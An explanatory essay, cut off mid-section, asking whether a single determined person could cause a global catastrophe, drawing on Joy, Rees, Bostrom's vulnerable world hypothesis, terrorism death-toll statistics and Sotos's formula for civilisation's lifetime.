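# Could one determined person cause a global catastrophe? Planning, time and individual destructive capability

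## What exactly is being asked?

Individual destructive capability is the most harm one person could cause by trying. For most of history it was small, because someone acting alone could kill only the people within reach, and killing on a larger scale took an army. Since about 2000, a number of scientists, technologists and philosophers have argued that new technology is increasing it, perhaps enough for one person to cause a global catastrophe. Others think this argument badly underestimates how hard that would be. The answer affects how freely laboratories should publish and how closely governments should watch their citizens. It also affects whether the danger many people now associate with advanced artificial intelligence would exist without that technology.

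The usual question is roughly whether one very capable person, a strong planner with unlimited time, could cause a global catastrophe without help from advanced AI. People give confident but conflicting answers. Much of the conflict comes from the wording, since "could", "catastrophe", "one person" and "unlimited time" each have several meanings, and changing the meaning of any one can change the answer from yes to no.

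### Where the worry came from

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set out the modern version of the worry in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes, so in practice only states had them. Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be different: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also argued that an organism or machine that copies itself, unlike a bomb, which goes off once, can keep multiplying after a single small act, so the size of the harm no longer depends on the size of the effort.

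Joy had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. Not all of the essay's forecasts have held up. Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule, would come by 2020, and it did not. His claim that knowledge alone can enable someone to make something dangerous is more important. It is a strong claim, because it fails if the work also takes practised skill, equipment and a long run of failures.

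The best-known image of this worry came three years later from Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) imagined ordinary citizens holding the destructive power that had belonged to the "handful of people" who led the nuclear superpowers. With millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. Times Higher Education, citing *Fortune* magazine, reported that Rees expected individuals to have such power in 20 to 25 years, or between 2023 and 2028.

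People who quote the doomsday button often leave out Rees's suspicion that a world with millions of such buttons might be too unstable ever to come about. He expected that well before that point, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. In 2003 that meant the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. Repeated attacks would then wear society down through fear and economic disruption, which is a much slower and less certain way to damage civilisation than a doomsday button.

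The Millennium Project's *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies* traces the term SIMAD, short for "single individual, massively destructive", to a scenario that the futures research group wrote in 2002. In late 2013, its Israeli branch polled about 50 experts. Half thought an attack by one person that kills 100,000 or more would come after 2075 or never, and the rest expected one before 2050. If they disagreed only about the speed of technology, I would expect their estimates to be spread more evenly. The split looks more like a disagreement about whether such an attack is possible at all.

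Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World* brought the label to a wider readership and described a Unabomber with far better tools. But the writer James Barrat, one of the two experts interviewed for it, doubted that a single person could build an AI capable of catastrophe. He thought that would take something closer in scale to the Manhattan Project than to the insights of a lone genius.

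The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the worry most briefly in a half-joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science, after Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes a version in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. IQ scores are roughly normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the minimum today were 160. About one person in 32,000 scores that high, or some 250,000 people in a world of eight billion. After 22 and a half years the minimum would be 145, which about one person in 740 reaches, or close to 11 million people. In this example, a 15-point drop in the requirement increases the number of people who meet it about fortyfold. Growth like this could take the world from a few experts with the ability to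 Rees's millions of fingers.

The starting figure of 160 is invented, and intelligence is only one of the things a person would need. *open problems in the law of mad science*, a forum post that takes the law seriously, still calls it "vague and imprecise". The post finds it implausible that the size of the drop and the interval have stayed fixed since the beginnings of empirical science, and guesses that both depend mostly on economic growth. It also notes that the law is bolder than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns what would follow if mass destruction became easy, while Yudkowsky's law claims that it is already getting easier.

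Sceptics reply that a plan is far from a result, because success also depends on materials, practical skill, luck and other people, and because defenders get better tools too. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet publicly against Rees.

### Capability is separate from intent

The word "could" makes this a question about capability rather than intent. The catastrophe would require both, but a government would want to act quite differently in a world where ten thousand people were able to kill millions and nobody was willing than in one where a great many were willing and nobody was able. Specialists usually treat the two separately. For example, the chapter on nuclear terrorism in the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) has a "demand side", on who wants such weapons, and a "supply side", on how far they could get.

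Capability has a loose end of its own. A person whose scheme would work once in a million tries "could" succeed only in the sense that a lottery ticket could win. A more useful question supposes a serious attempt and asks for the chance that it reaches some level of harm:

P(deaths ≥ T, given that a person of this kind, with these means and this much time, tries)

Here T is the threshold. The expected number of catastrophes a year is roughly this chance multiplied by the number of attempts a year. One serious attempt a decade, each with a one in a thousand chance, would lead to one catastrophe every ten thousand years on average. Two people may both accept those numbers even if one says "it could happen" and the other says "it won't."

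### How much harm is a catastrophe?

Published thresholds differ enormously. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would fall short of a global catastrophe, and that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage would qualify even if some region of the world escaped. They deliberately leave the range between these figures vague. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, took the upper figures as the definition. Ten million deaths, about one in 800 people now alive, is a convenient lower bar.

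Other researchers set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, so it easily meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Bostrom and Cirkovic define an existential risk more narrowly, as one that threatens the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss in its quality of life. A disaster that killed billions would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. Lawmakers use similar words for much smaller events. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, counts as "catastrophic" a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the bill's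 50-person threshold.

Forecasts also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent. Among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, the medians were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. These figures cover every cause, from war to runaway AI, so a lone person can account for only part of the risk, and the figures don't show how large that part is.

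### Who counts as one person?

A lone actor is someone who plans and carries out an attack without belonging to a group or commanding an institution. "Lone" can't be taken strictly, because nobody makes all their own tools, so The Millennium Project writes of someone "acting essentially alone". Its definition also requires a political, religious or ideological aim. That requirement suits the study of terrorism, but it would exclude a person who simply wanted everyone dead, and capability does not depend on motive.

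An office-holder's power to destroy comes with the position. When a president orders a nuclear strike, one person makes the decision, but the order has no effect without the officers who carry it out and the state that built the missiles. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples of past disasters that killed more than ten million people include the two world wars, the Nazi genocides, Stalinist rule and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Individual leaders played a large part in several of these, but nobody caused any of them alone.

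A person who starts with no office can also set others in motion, for example as a prophet, an agitator, or an assassin whose shot starts a war. The same list includes the Taiping Rebellion of 1851 to 1864, whose leader, Hong Xiuquan, had been a village schoolteacher and had repeatedly failed the imperial examinations. In one sense Hong plainly caused those deaths, since there would have been no such rebellion without him. But millions of other people made choices along the way, and another schoolteacher with the same visions might have caused no deaths in a calmer decade. If Hong's influence depended on the conditions of his time, it is odd to count it as a capability of his own.

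### What would "unlimited time" give a planner?

Planning ability here means being able to break a distant goal into steps, foresee what will go wrong and change course without giving up. How much it helps depends on what kind of time the planner has.

The most ordinary reading gives the person a lifetime to prepare, with forty or fifty adult years and no deadline. A good planner could use that time to train, save money and learn from failures while attracting little notice. Kaczynski's 17-year bombing campaign shows that such patience exists, but it killed three people, so patience alone does not necessarily lead to large-scale harm. A patient person might also spend those decades seeking high office, but gaining it would change the question, because an office-holder is no longer a lone actor.

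A different assumption is that the planner doesn't age and has no deadline. Philosophers were not alone in considering this. In 2000, Joy was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who foresaw people becoming nearly immortal by merging with machines. A planner with centuries to live could wait, as no mortal could, until other people's inventions had made the hard steps easy. Planning would then be largely a matter of timing and staying committed, but everyone else would have the same centuries to improve their defences.

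In the purest version of the question, one person has unlimited time to think. Time stops for everyone else while this person works through every book and every contingency. Planning ability matters most in this version because the person has nothing else to use. The person would avoid mistakes of reasoning and find the best plan that existing knowledge allows, but could not, by thinking alone, learn what only an experiment would reveal or gain money, manual skill or a colleague's trust.

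These readings lead to different answers:

| Who | Kind of time | Harm | A plausible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Ordinary lifetime | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt | Yes, it has happened |
| Lone actor | Ordinary lifetime | 10 million deaths | Disputed, with no known case |
| Lone actor | Unlimited time to think | 10 million deaths | Perhaps, if knowledge is all that is missing, as Joy feared |
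| Lone actor | Life without ageing | 10 million deaths | Likelier, unless defences keep pace |
| Office-holder | Years in power | 10 million deaths | Yes, if others obey |
| Person who sets others in motion | Ordinary lifetime | 10 million deaths | Arguably yes, in the right conditions |
| Any of them | Any | Human extinction | Much the hardest to believe |

Many bad arguments use evidence from one row to support a claim about another. Stalin's death toll is very little evidence of what a person with no secret police could do. Similarly, no lone killer has come near ten million deaths, which is decent evidence about people with ordinary lifespans and the tools of their own day, but much weaker evidence about somebody who could wait three hundred years.

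## How much harm have single people done, and were they trying to do more?

As far as anyone knows, no lone actor has ever killed more than a few hundred people. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares the deadliest attackers who acted without an organisation and over a few days at most. Woo Bum-kon, a South Korean policeman, killed between 56 and 62 people in 1982. Anders Breivik killed 77 in Norway in 2011, and an attacker in Nice killed at least 84 in 2016. Chinese authorities blamed one man for bombings that killed 108 people in Shijiazhuang in 2001.

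Some people outside Branwen's list killed more. One man's attack on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, led to 192 deaths in 2003. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 killed the 149 other people on board. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, may have the largest well-documented total. A public inquiry found that he had murdered 215 patients over 23 years, and it suspected more. Shipman and the co-pilot were a little like office-holders, because they had jobs in which strangers trusted them with their lives.

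Ten million deaths is about 46,500 times Shipman's total. It is more than 3,000 times the death toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks, which 19 hijackers carried out with the support of an organisation.

If planning and patience were the main things limiting the damage, the best-prepared killers ought to have the highest totals. Mostly they don't:

| Person | Preparation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Woo Bum-kon | None, after an argument | 56 to 62 |
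| Anders Breivik | About two years or more | 77 |
| Bruce Ivins (never tried) | A career as a microbiologist | 5 |
| Theodore Kaczynski | A campaign of 17 years | 3 |
| Harold Shipman | Medical training, then 23 years of killing | At least 215 |

Kaczynski killed about one person every six years on average. But he targeted particular people with his bombs. Lossin recounts in *What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber* (2022) that Kaczynski also threatened another bombing to get his 35,000-word manifesto into *The Washington Post*. The low toll is therefore weak evidence of how many people he could have killed if he had been trying to kill many.

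Bruce Ivins had more relevant skill. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory and had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. The FBI concluded that Ivins, acting alone, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never came to trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an expert with professional access killed fewer people than many untrained gunmen have. But the notes in the letters warned their readers, some by advising them to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Investigators thought the motive was to revive support for the vaccine programme.

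Branwen reports that Breivik apparently spent two years on a 1,500-page manifesto and began buying supplies months ahead. He wanted to kill more people than he did. At his trial, he said he had aimed to kill everyone on the island where most of his victims died, which was roughly 600 people. Even if he had succeeded, the death toll would have been in the hundreds, more than 10,000 times too small for a global catastrophe.

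Shipman is the exception in the table, because his skill and patience clearly raised the total. Even so, he murdered about nine people a year, and at that rate killing ten million would take over a million years. Even a very good planner couldn't kill that many people one at a time. Anyone who reached ten million would have to do something quite different from what these five did, so their totals are a weak guide to whether it is possible.

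### Why the worst case so far is a poor guide

Whether the highest toll on record is a rough ceiling depends on how tolls are distributed. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, and nobody expects to meet a man of five metres, because heights cluster around their average and the chance of an extreme one falls very fast. Other quantities have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that values far above the average are rare but still frequent enough to matter, and a few of them can account for much of the total.

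Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, explain the difference by imagining that American heights kept roughly their real average but followed a power law, one kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. If you measured a few thousand of these people, you would still have very little idea how tall the tallest person in the country was.

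Death tolls from terrorist attacks vary far more than people's heights do. Among the 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968 that Clauset and colleagues studied, the average toll was 4.35. The largest was 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001, about 630 times the average.

In a power law, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x raised to a negative power:

P(deaths ≥ x) ∝ x^−(α − 1)

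For attacks that killed at least ten people, the best estimate of α is about 2.4, which makes the power −1.4. Attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 25 times as rare, since 10^1.4 is about 25. The deadliest of n attacks will typically have about the death toll that only one attack in n reaches, and by the same formula that toll rises in proportion to n^(1/1.4). Ten times as many attacks should therefore make the worst one about five times as deadly. So the record toll partly reflects how many attacks there have been, and we should expect it to rise even if attackers never become more capable.

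Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the New York attack was a statistical outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York one. The deadliest remaining attack, in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people. They then drew a random sample of the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in the sample, and calculated the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

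A power law gave a chance of 30 per cent over the 40 years, or 35 per cent when the procedure also estimated where the tail begins. The stretched exponential and the log-normal, whose tails eventually fall away faster, fitted the data about equally well and gave 19 and 11 per cent. All of these estimates are too high for the attack to count as a freak event. Clauset and Woodard got a similar answer using only attacks up to 1998, so someone working then could have seen that an attack several times worse than any before it was a real possibility.

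These probabilities are hard to get a feel for. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that an 11 to 35 per cent chance over 40 years sounds ominous, but the equivalent daily chance of around 1 in 100,000 sounds negligible. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more, putting the chance of another attack on that scale anywhere from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the curve used and on whether there were 400 deadly attacks a year or 10,000.

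An attack that kills ten million people would be about 3,600 times as deadly as one that kills 2,749. If the power law holds up to that size and there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the 2007 level, such an attack would happen about once in 1.8 million years. But Clauset and Woodard found a much heavier tail, with α of about 1.93, among the 12 per cent of attacks in which attacker and target came from different countries. Extending that curve gives one attack of ten million deaths in about 20,000 years. The log-normal would make it far rarer than either estimate. The curves give roughly similar estimates for an attack of 2,749 deaths but enormously different ones for ten million, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

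Taken literally, the curve for international attacks also has an infinite average, which is impossible because the number of possible victims is finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dealt with this problem for 2,000 years of wars. They converted the bounded death tolls into a variable with no upper limit, analysed its tail and used the result to estimate the average death toll on the original scale. This estimate was considerably larger than the average for the recorded wars. Such a gap is typical of heavy tails, because a few enormous events contribute much of the true average and most periods of history don't contain one.

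That should make anyone cautious about taking comfort from a clean record. But the heavy tail of terrorism doesn't show that lone actors can do enormous harm, because Clauset and Woodard's method takes no account of who carried out an attack, and groups carried out the deadliest ones. A lone actor may face limits that a group does not. The smooth curve may also result partly from pooling different kinds of attack. Clauset and Wiegel (2009) report in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that the power law holds when researchers separate attacks by weapon or by the target country's level of development, but not when they separate them by region or tactic.

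Pinker objects more generally that the few points at the far end of such distributions "generally misbehave", straying from the smooth curve and making estimation impossible, so that "all we know is that very bad things can happen." He is right that nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from this curve, but if the tail is impossible to estimate, nobody can use it to show that the chance is tiny either. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Émile Torres replies that knowing very bad things can happen is reason enough to spend modest sums on studying them.

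### How often does anyone attack?

The researcher Rose Hadshar estimated how common attacks are, rather than how deadly, by taking the average number of attacks a year in the Global Terrorism Database from 2010 to 2019 and dividing it by population. Worldwide, there was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people, compared with one for every 3,000,000 in Western countries. In a world of eight billion people, the global rate means more than 11,000 attacks a year. Hadshar thinks the Western rate may be the better guide if access to the most dangerous new technologies stays concentrated in richer and more stable countries.

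Hadshar cautions that the database misses some attacks, that calling someone a terrorist is a political act, and that terrorism is hard to separate from mass murder, guerrilla war and state-sponsored violence. When she compared smaller groups, such as the supporters of particular causes, the rates differed by a factor of about 100. But she had picked the groups whose data were easiest to find, and estimates of their size were often poor.

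Her most important warning is that most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and that attackers who want everyone dead must be far rarer than attackers in general. The rates also count attacks, not attackers, and one organisation can carry out hundreds. They are closer to a very loose upper limit on how many people would destroy the world if given the chance, at least among those who act on their wishes. It would be badly wrong to conclude from them that one person in 700,000 would do so.

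### Most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as they can

Branwen begins with how little most terrorists achieve. In the database he uses, only 35 per cent of attacks injure anyone. Yet people with no training and hardly any preparation have killed dozens. A terrorist group with years to prepare and hundreds of thousands of dollars ought to be able to kill far more, but very few do. Either the groups are inept or killing isn't their main aim. Stupidity or fanaticism might explain one group's failures, but Branwen doesn't think it can explain the failures of nearly all groups over such a long period.

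A companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, proposes that terrorists want company and status. It draws on research by the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that in 28 well-known campaigns, attacks on civilians achieved none of the groups' stated policy goals. A larger study of 648 groups found that 4 per cent obtained their strategic demands. Groups with the same political programme often fight each other more than their common enemy, and many carry on after their stated grievance has gone. This behaviour makes more sense if members mainly want company and status than if they mainly want to change a policy. Studies of recruits also find that many join through friends and family and stay for the sense of belonging.

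This explanation is fairly convincing for groups but less so for lone actors, who haven't joined one, although some may want fame. Another explanation, which Branwen mentions and doubts, is that terrorists choose spectacular attacks because they want publicity more than deaths. That would fit Kaczynski better than a desire for comradeship does.

Branwen also thinks that people have great destructive power but could use it fully only by giving up everything else they care about, which almost nobody is willing to do. In his view, true fanatics barely exist. If he is right, there is little historical evidence about how much harm the determined planner of the original question, who would spend a lifetime on one goal, could do.

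Branwen shows that many attackers could have killed dozens or hundreds of people and didn't, but that isn't evidence that any of them could have killed millions. The obstacles to killing 10,000 times as many people may be of a completely different kind.

### Who has wanted everyone dead?

A better test would look at people who did want to end humanity, and Torres has tried to find them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would deliberately press a doomsday button like the ones Rees imagined. That person would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal (wanting to kill everyone), because human extinction would include their own death. Few people are both. States and political terrorists generally want to survive, and suicide bombers usually die for a group that they hope will outlive them. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army,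 which wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland and could not have done so if humanity were extinct.

Three of the five kinds of agent in Torres's typology could be lone actors: religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and what Torres calls idiosyncratic actors, whose motives are personal. The other two are superintelligent machines and rogue states.

Torres thinks the idiosyncratic type may have the most potential members, and gives the example of the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Hundreds might have died if their plan had worked. Torres believes the pair would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. Perhaps they would have, but this is a guess about two dead people, and hating a school is very different from hating all of humanity.

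Torres's examples of environmental extremists include James Lee, who wanted people to stop having children and took hostages in 2010. Police shot and killed Lee, and nobody else died. Torres also includes Kaczynski, but describes him as wanting industrial civilisation to collapse, not as wanting everyone dead. Fleming (2024) reports in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* that large studies of environmental activism have found only one apparent case of an environmentally motivated terrorist, Kaczynski.

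Most of the religious cases are groups. Some, like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to bring about an apocalypse but expected their members to survive it. Others killed only themselves, like Heaven's Gate, whose 39 members died together in 1997. Torres found no notable group that set out to destroy everyone, including itself.

Someone who aimed for ten million deaths, though, could expect to survive. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, accounts for this by sorting people by goal instead of motive. There are four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their final aim. All four matter for a threshold of ten million deaths, so there are more people to worry about than the search for suicidal omnicides suggests.

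Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that, among eight billion people, it is almost certain that at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. They find it reassuring that this would currently be much harder for one person than for several working together. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies support killing everyone. The most plausible, in their view, are the belief that the world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow, the belief that nature would be better off without us, and an extreme form of the moral view that reducing suffering matters most.

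They also give examples of people who had such wishes but killed nobody. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who lived as a fisherman, said he was ready to press a button and die if it meant that millions of others would die too. The radical environmental group RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such people have vastly exceeded their capabilities, and that the chance of terrorists ending humanity or civilisation is extremely low for the near to medium term.

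Hardly anyone in these surveys both wanted to kill millions and had the professional skill to make a serious attempt. Ivins, if guilty, had the skill but apparently did not want to kill that many people. Lee seems to have wanted to, but he lacked the skill.

### Is the rarity itself reassuring?

Sceptics see this gap as good news. Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, writes that the danger depends on several proportions: how many people want mass murder, how many of those are competent to build an effective weapon, how many of their schemes work, and how many of the successes end civilisation instead of being "a nuisance, a blow, or even a disaster, after which life goes on". Each proportion is small, so their product is very small.

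The low number of ordinary attacks supports the first step. In *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), Schneier asked why attacks were so rare if a simple one is fairly easy. GOOD's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* summarises his answer, which is partly that terrorism is harder than it sounds and partly that terrorists are much scarcer than people believe. In a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier's *John Mueller and Mark Stewart on the Risks of Terrorism* (2018), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart go further and reject the idea that good security explains the low death toll. They conclude that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because terrorists "don't exist there".

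As an argument about how much danger we have been in, this is strong, because few attempts mean few chances of a catastrophe. It does much less to show that a determined person would fail. Suppose that n serious and skilled attempts have all failed, and call the chance of success in each one p. The largest p that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that solves:

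(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If 300 attempts had all failed, the chance of success per attempt (p) could be no more than about 1 per cent, but after only five failures it could be as high as 45 per cent. The number of serious attempts by skilled lone actors to kill millions seems much closer to five than to 300, and may be zero.

A sceptic can fairly answer that we know how badly past attempts failed, as well as how many did. Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money than any lone actor, and its best-known attack killed 13. Five serious attempts that each fall short by a factor of a hundred thousand give much less reason to think the next could succeed than five that kill hundreds of thousands and just miss the threshold.

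The lack of skilled attempts might also be evidence that such attacks are hard to carry out. Specialists are best placed to judge the difficulty, and some may never have tried because they could tell that their plan wouldn't work. Patient planners may be missing from the record because they were caught before they could act. As Schneier notes, people who take a long time to plan are more likely to get caught.

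But a simpler explanation is that people with the relevant skills usually have careers, colleagues and a good deal to lose, and don't want to kill anyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar point that people seldom have both the ability and the motive. The casualty record would look much the same under either explanation. If we are safe because the task is too hard, that safety should last as long as the task stays hard, but if we depend on the good character of the few people who have the skill, we will become less safe as it spreads to people with worse intentions.

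## If very many people could do it, would one of them?

If the skill to kill millions ever became common, the decency of most people would no longer be much protection, because a few exceptions would be enough. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes this argument by imagining a different history of nuclear weapons. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction could release the energy in atoms. Building a bomb took several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to make, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had such weapons. In Bostrom's version, anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

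Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation would have spread the secret. If the American government had believed him and banned nuclear physics, students removed from their courses would have speculated about why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. After the loss of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing them. Bostrom calls that the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

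Nobody can make a nuclear weapon this way, but people learned how hard it is to make one only by doing the physics. Bostrom attributes it to luck that making one turned out to be hard.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the easy nukes story, civilisation falls because hundreds of people who have never met each destroy one city. They might do it out of hatred, for revenge, as part of an extortion plot, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks that one person would still find it formidably hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them to hundreds of cities, even if making the first were simple.

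Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would mean over 8,000 today. This is a guess, and Torres found far fewer when searching for people who wanted to kill everyone, themselves included. But the easy nukes scenario requires only people who would blow up one city, and they are much less unusual than the people Torres was looking for.

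Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Loosely stated, his hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

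Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and some, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That death toll is far above the lower threshold of ten million but well short of extinction.

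The hypothesis depends on a technology that may never exist. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether such a technology is possible, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed, because people could change the conditions that make the technology so dangerous.

How easy a destructive technology must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities would probably survive. If the same team could, in the same time, make something that killed billions in a single use, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He also describes vulnerabilities that involve states with an incentive to attack first, the combined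 effect of many small harms, and accidents, but only the kind in these examples depends on individuals who want to destroy.

### How long would civilisation last?

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, by the physician John Sotos (2017), turned this argument into a formula. Sotos wanted to know whether astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations because civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after the means to do so become widespread.

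Suppose that N people are able to end civilisation, and that each has the same chance, P, of doing so in any one year. A given person gets through the year without doing it with probability 1 − P. If everyone acts independently, the chance that all N of them do is (1 − P)^N, and the chance that civilisation survives for y years is:

(1 − P)^(N × y)

The median lifetime is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

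median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.69 divided by N × P. Civilisation's median survival time therefore falls to a tenth if ten times as many people have the ability, and grows tenfold if each of them is a tenth as likely to use it.

Sotos (2021) worked out several cases with P at one in a million in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. The paper mainly compares the danger from people with the danger from a superintelligence, but the cases don't depend on that comparison. The last column below adds the chance of getting through 25 years without a catastrophe.

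| People able to end civilisation (N) | Median lifetime | Expected catastrophes a year (N × P) | Chance of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 0.003 | 93 per cent |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 0.03 | 47 per cent |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 0.18 | 1 per cent |

These lifetimes are surprisingly short given how unlikely each person is to cause a catastrophe. Someone with a one in a million chance each year would have to live for about 700,000 years before they were more likely than not to have caused one. Sotos argues that when enough people have the ability, even a group this trustworthy is likely to include someone who eventually uses it.

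The case of 180,000 people doesn't fit the record very well. If, for 25 years, that many people had each been able to end civilisation, with a P of one in a million, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been only about 1 per cent. Civilisation is still here, which suggests that N or P is smaller than this case assumes.

The record doesn't show that the danger is small, though. Sotos based the 180,000 on people who published research between 2008 and 2015. If the number reached that level only at the end of 2015, there have been about 11 quiet years. The chance of that is 14 per cent, so it is not very surprising. Even 25 quiet years would rule out only rates above 0.12 catastrophes a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A rate just below that would still give civilisation a median lifetime of about six years. The count of quiet years is also subject to a selection effect,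 because anyone making it must live in a world that has had some.

### Who is able to do it?

The count is a better reason to doubt the shortest lifetime. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, for articles on genetic techniques. He found about 585,000, with 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on at least five articles. He calls this a maximum, partly because some people publish under more than one name. He writes that the number of people engineering organisms is certainly far smaller.

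But N is supposed to include only people who could make or obtain the weapon, deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation, and be certain to succeed if they tried. By that standard, Sotos's earlier paper put the current N at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Both hold office, so the number of lone actors was zero. With N at 2 and P still at one in a million, the median lifetime would be about 350,000 years. Almost all of the difference between that and 3.8 years comes from assuming that people who have published several papers on genetics could end civilisation.

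In the later paper, Sotos considers the possibility that the work would take a great deal of money as well as knowledge. If it took a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families were rich enough in 2021, and at the same P the median lifetime would be 251 years. If it took ten billion, only 228 were rich enough. Money alone can't supply skill or willing staff, so these figures, like the number of authors, don't show how many people could do it.

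### Is one in a million a reasonable guess?

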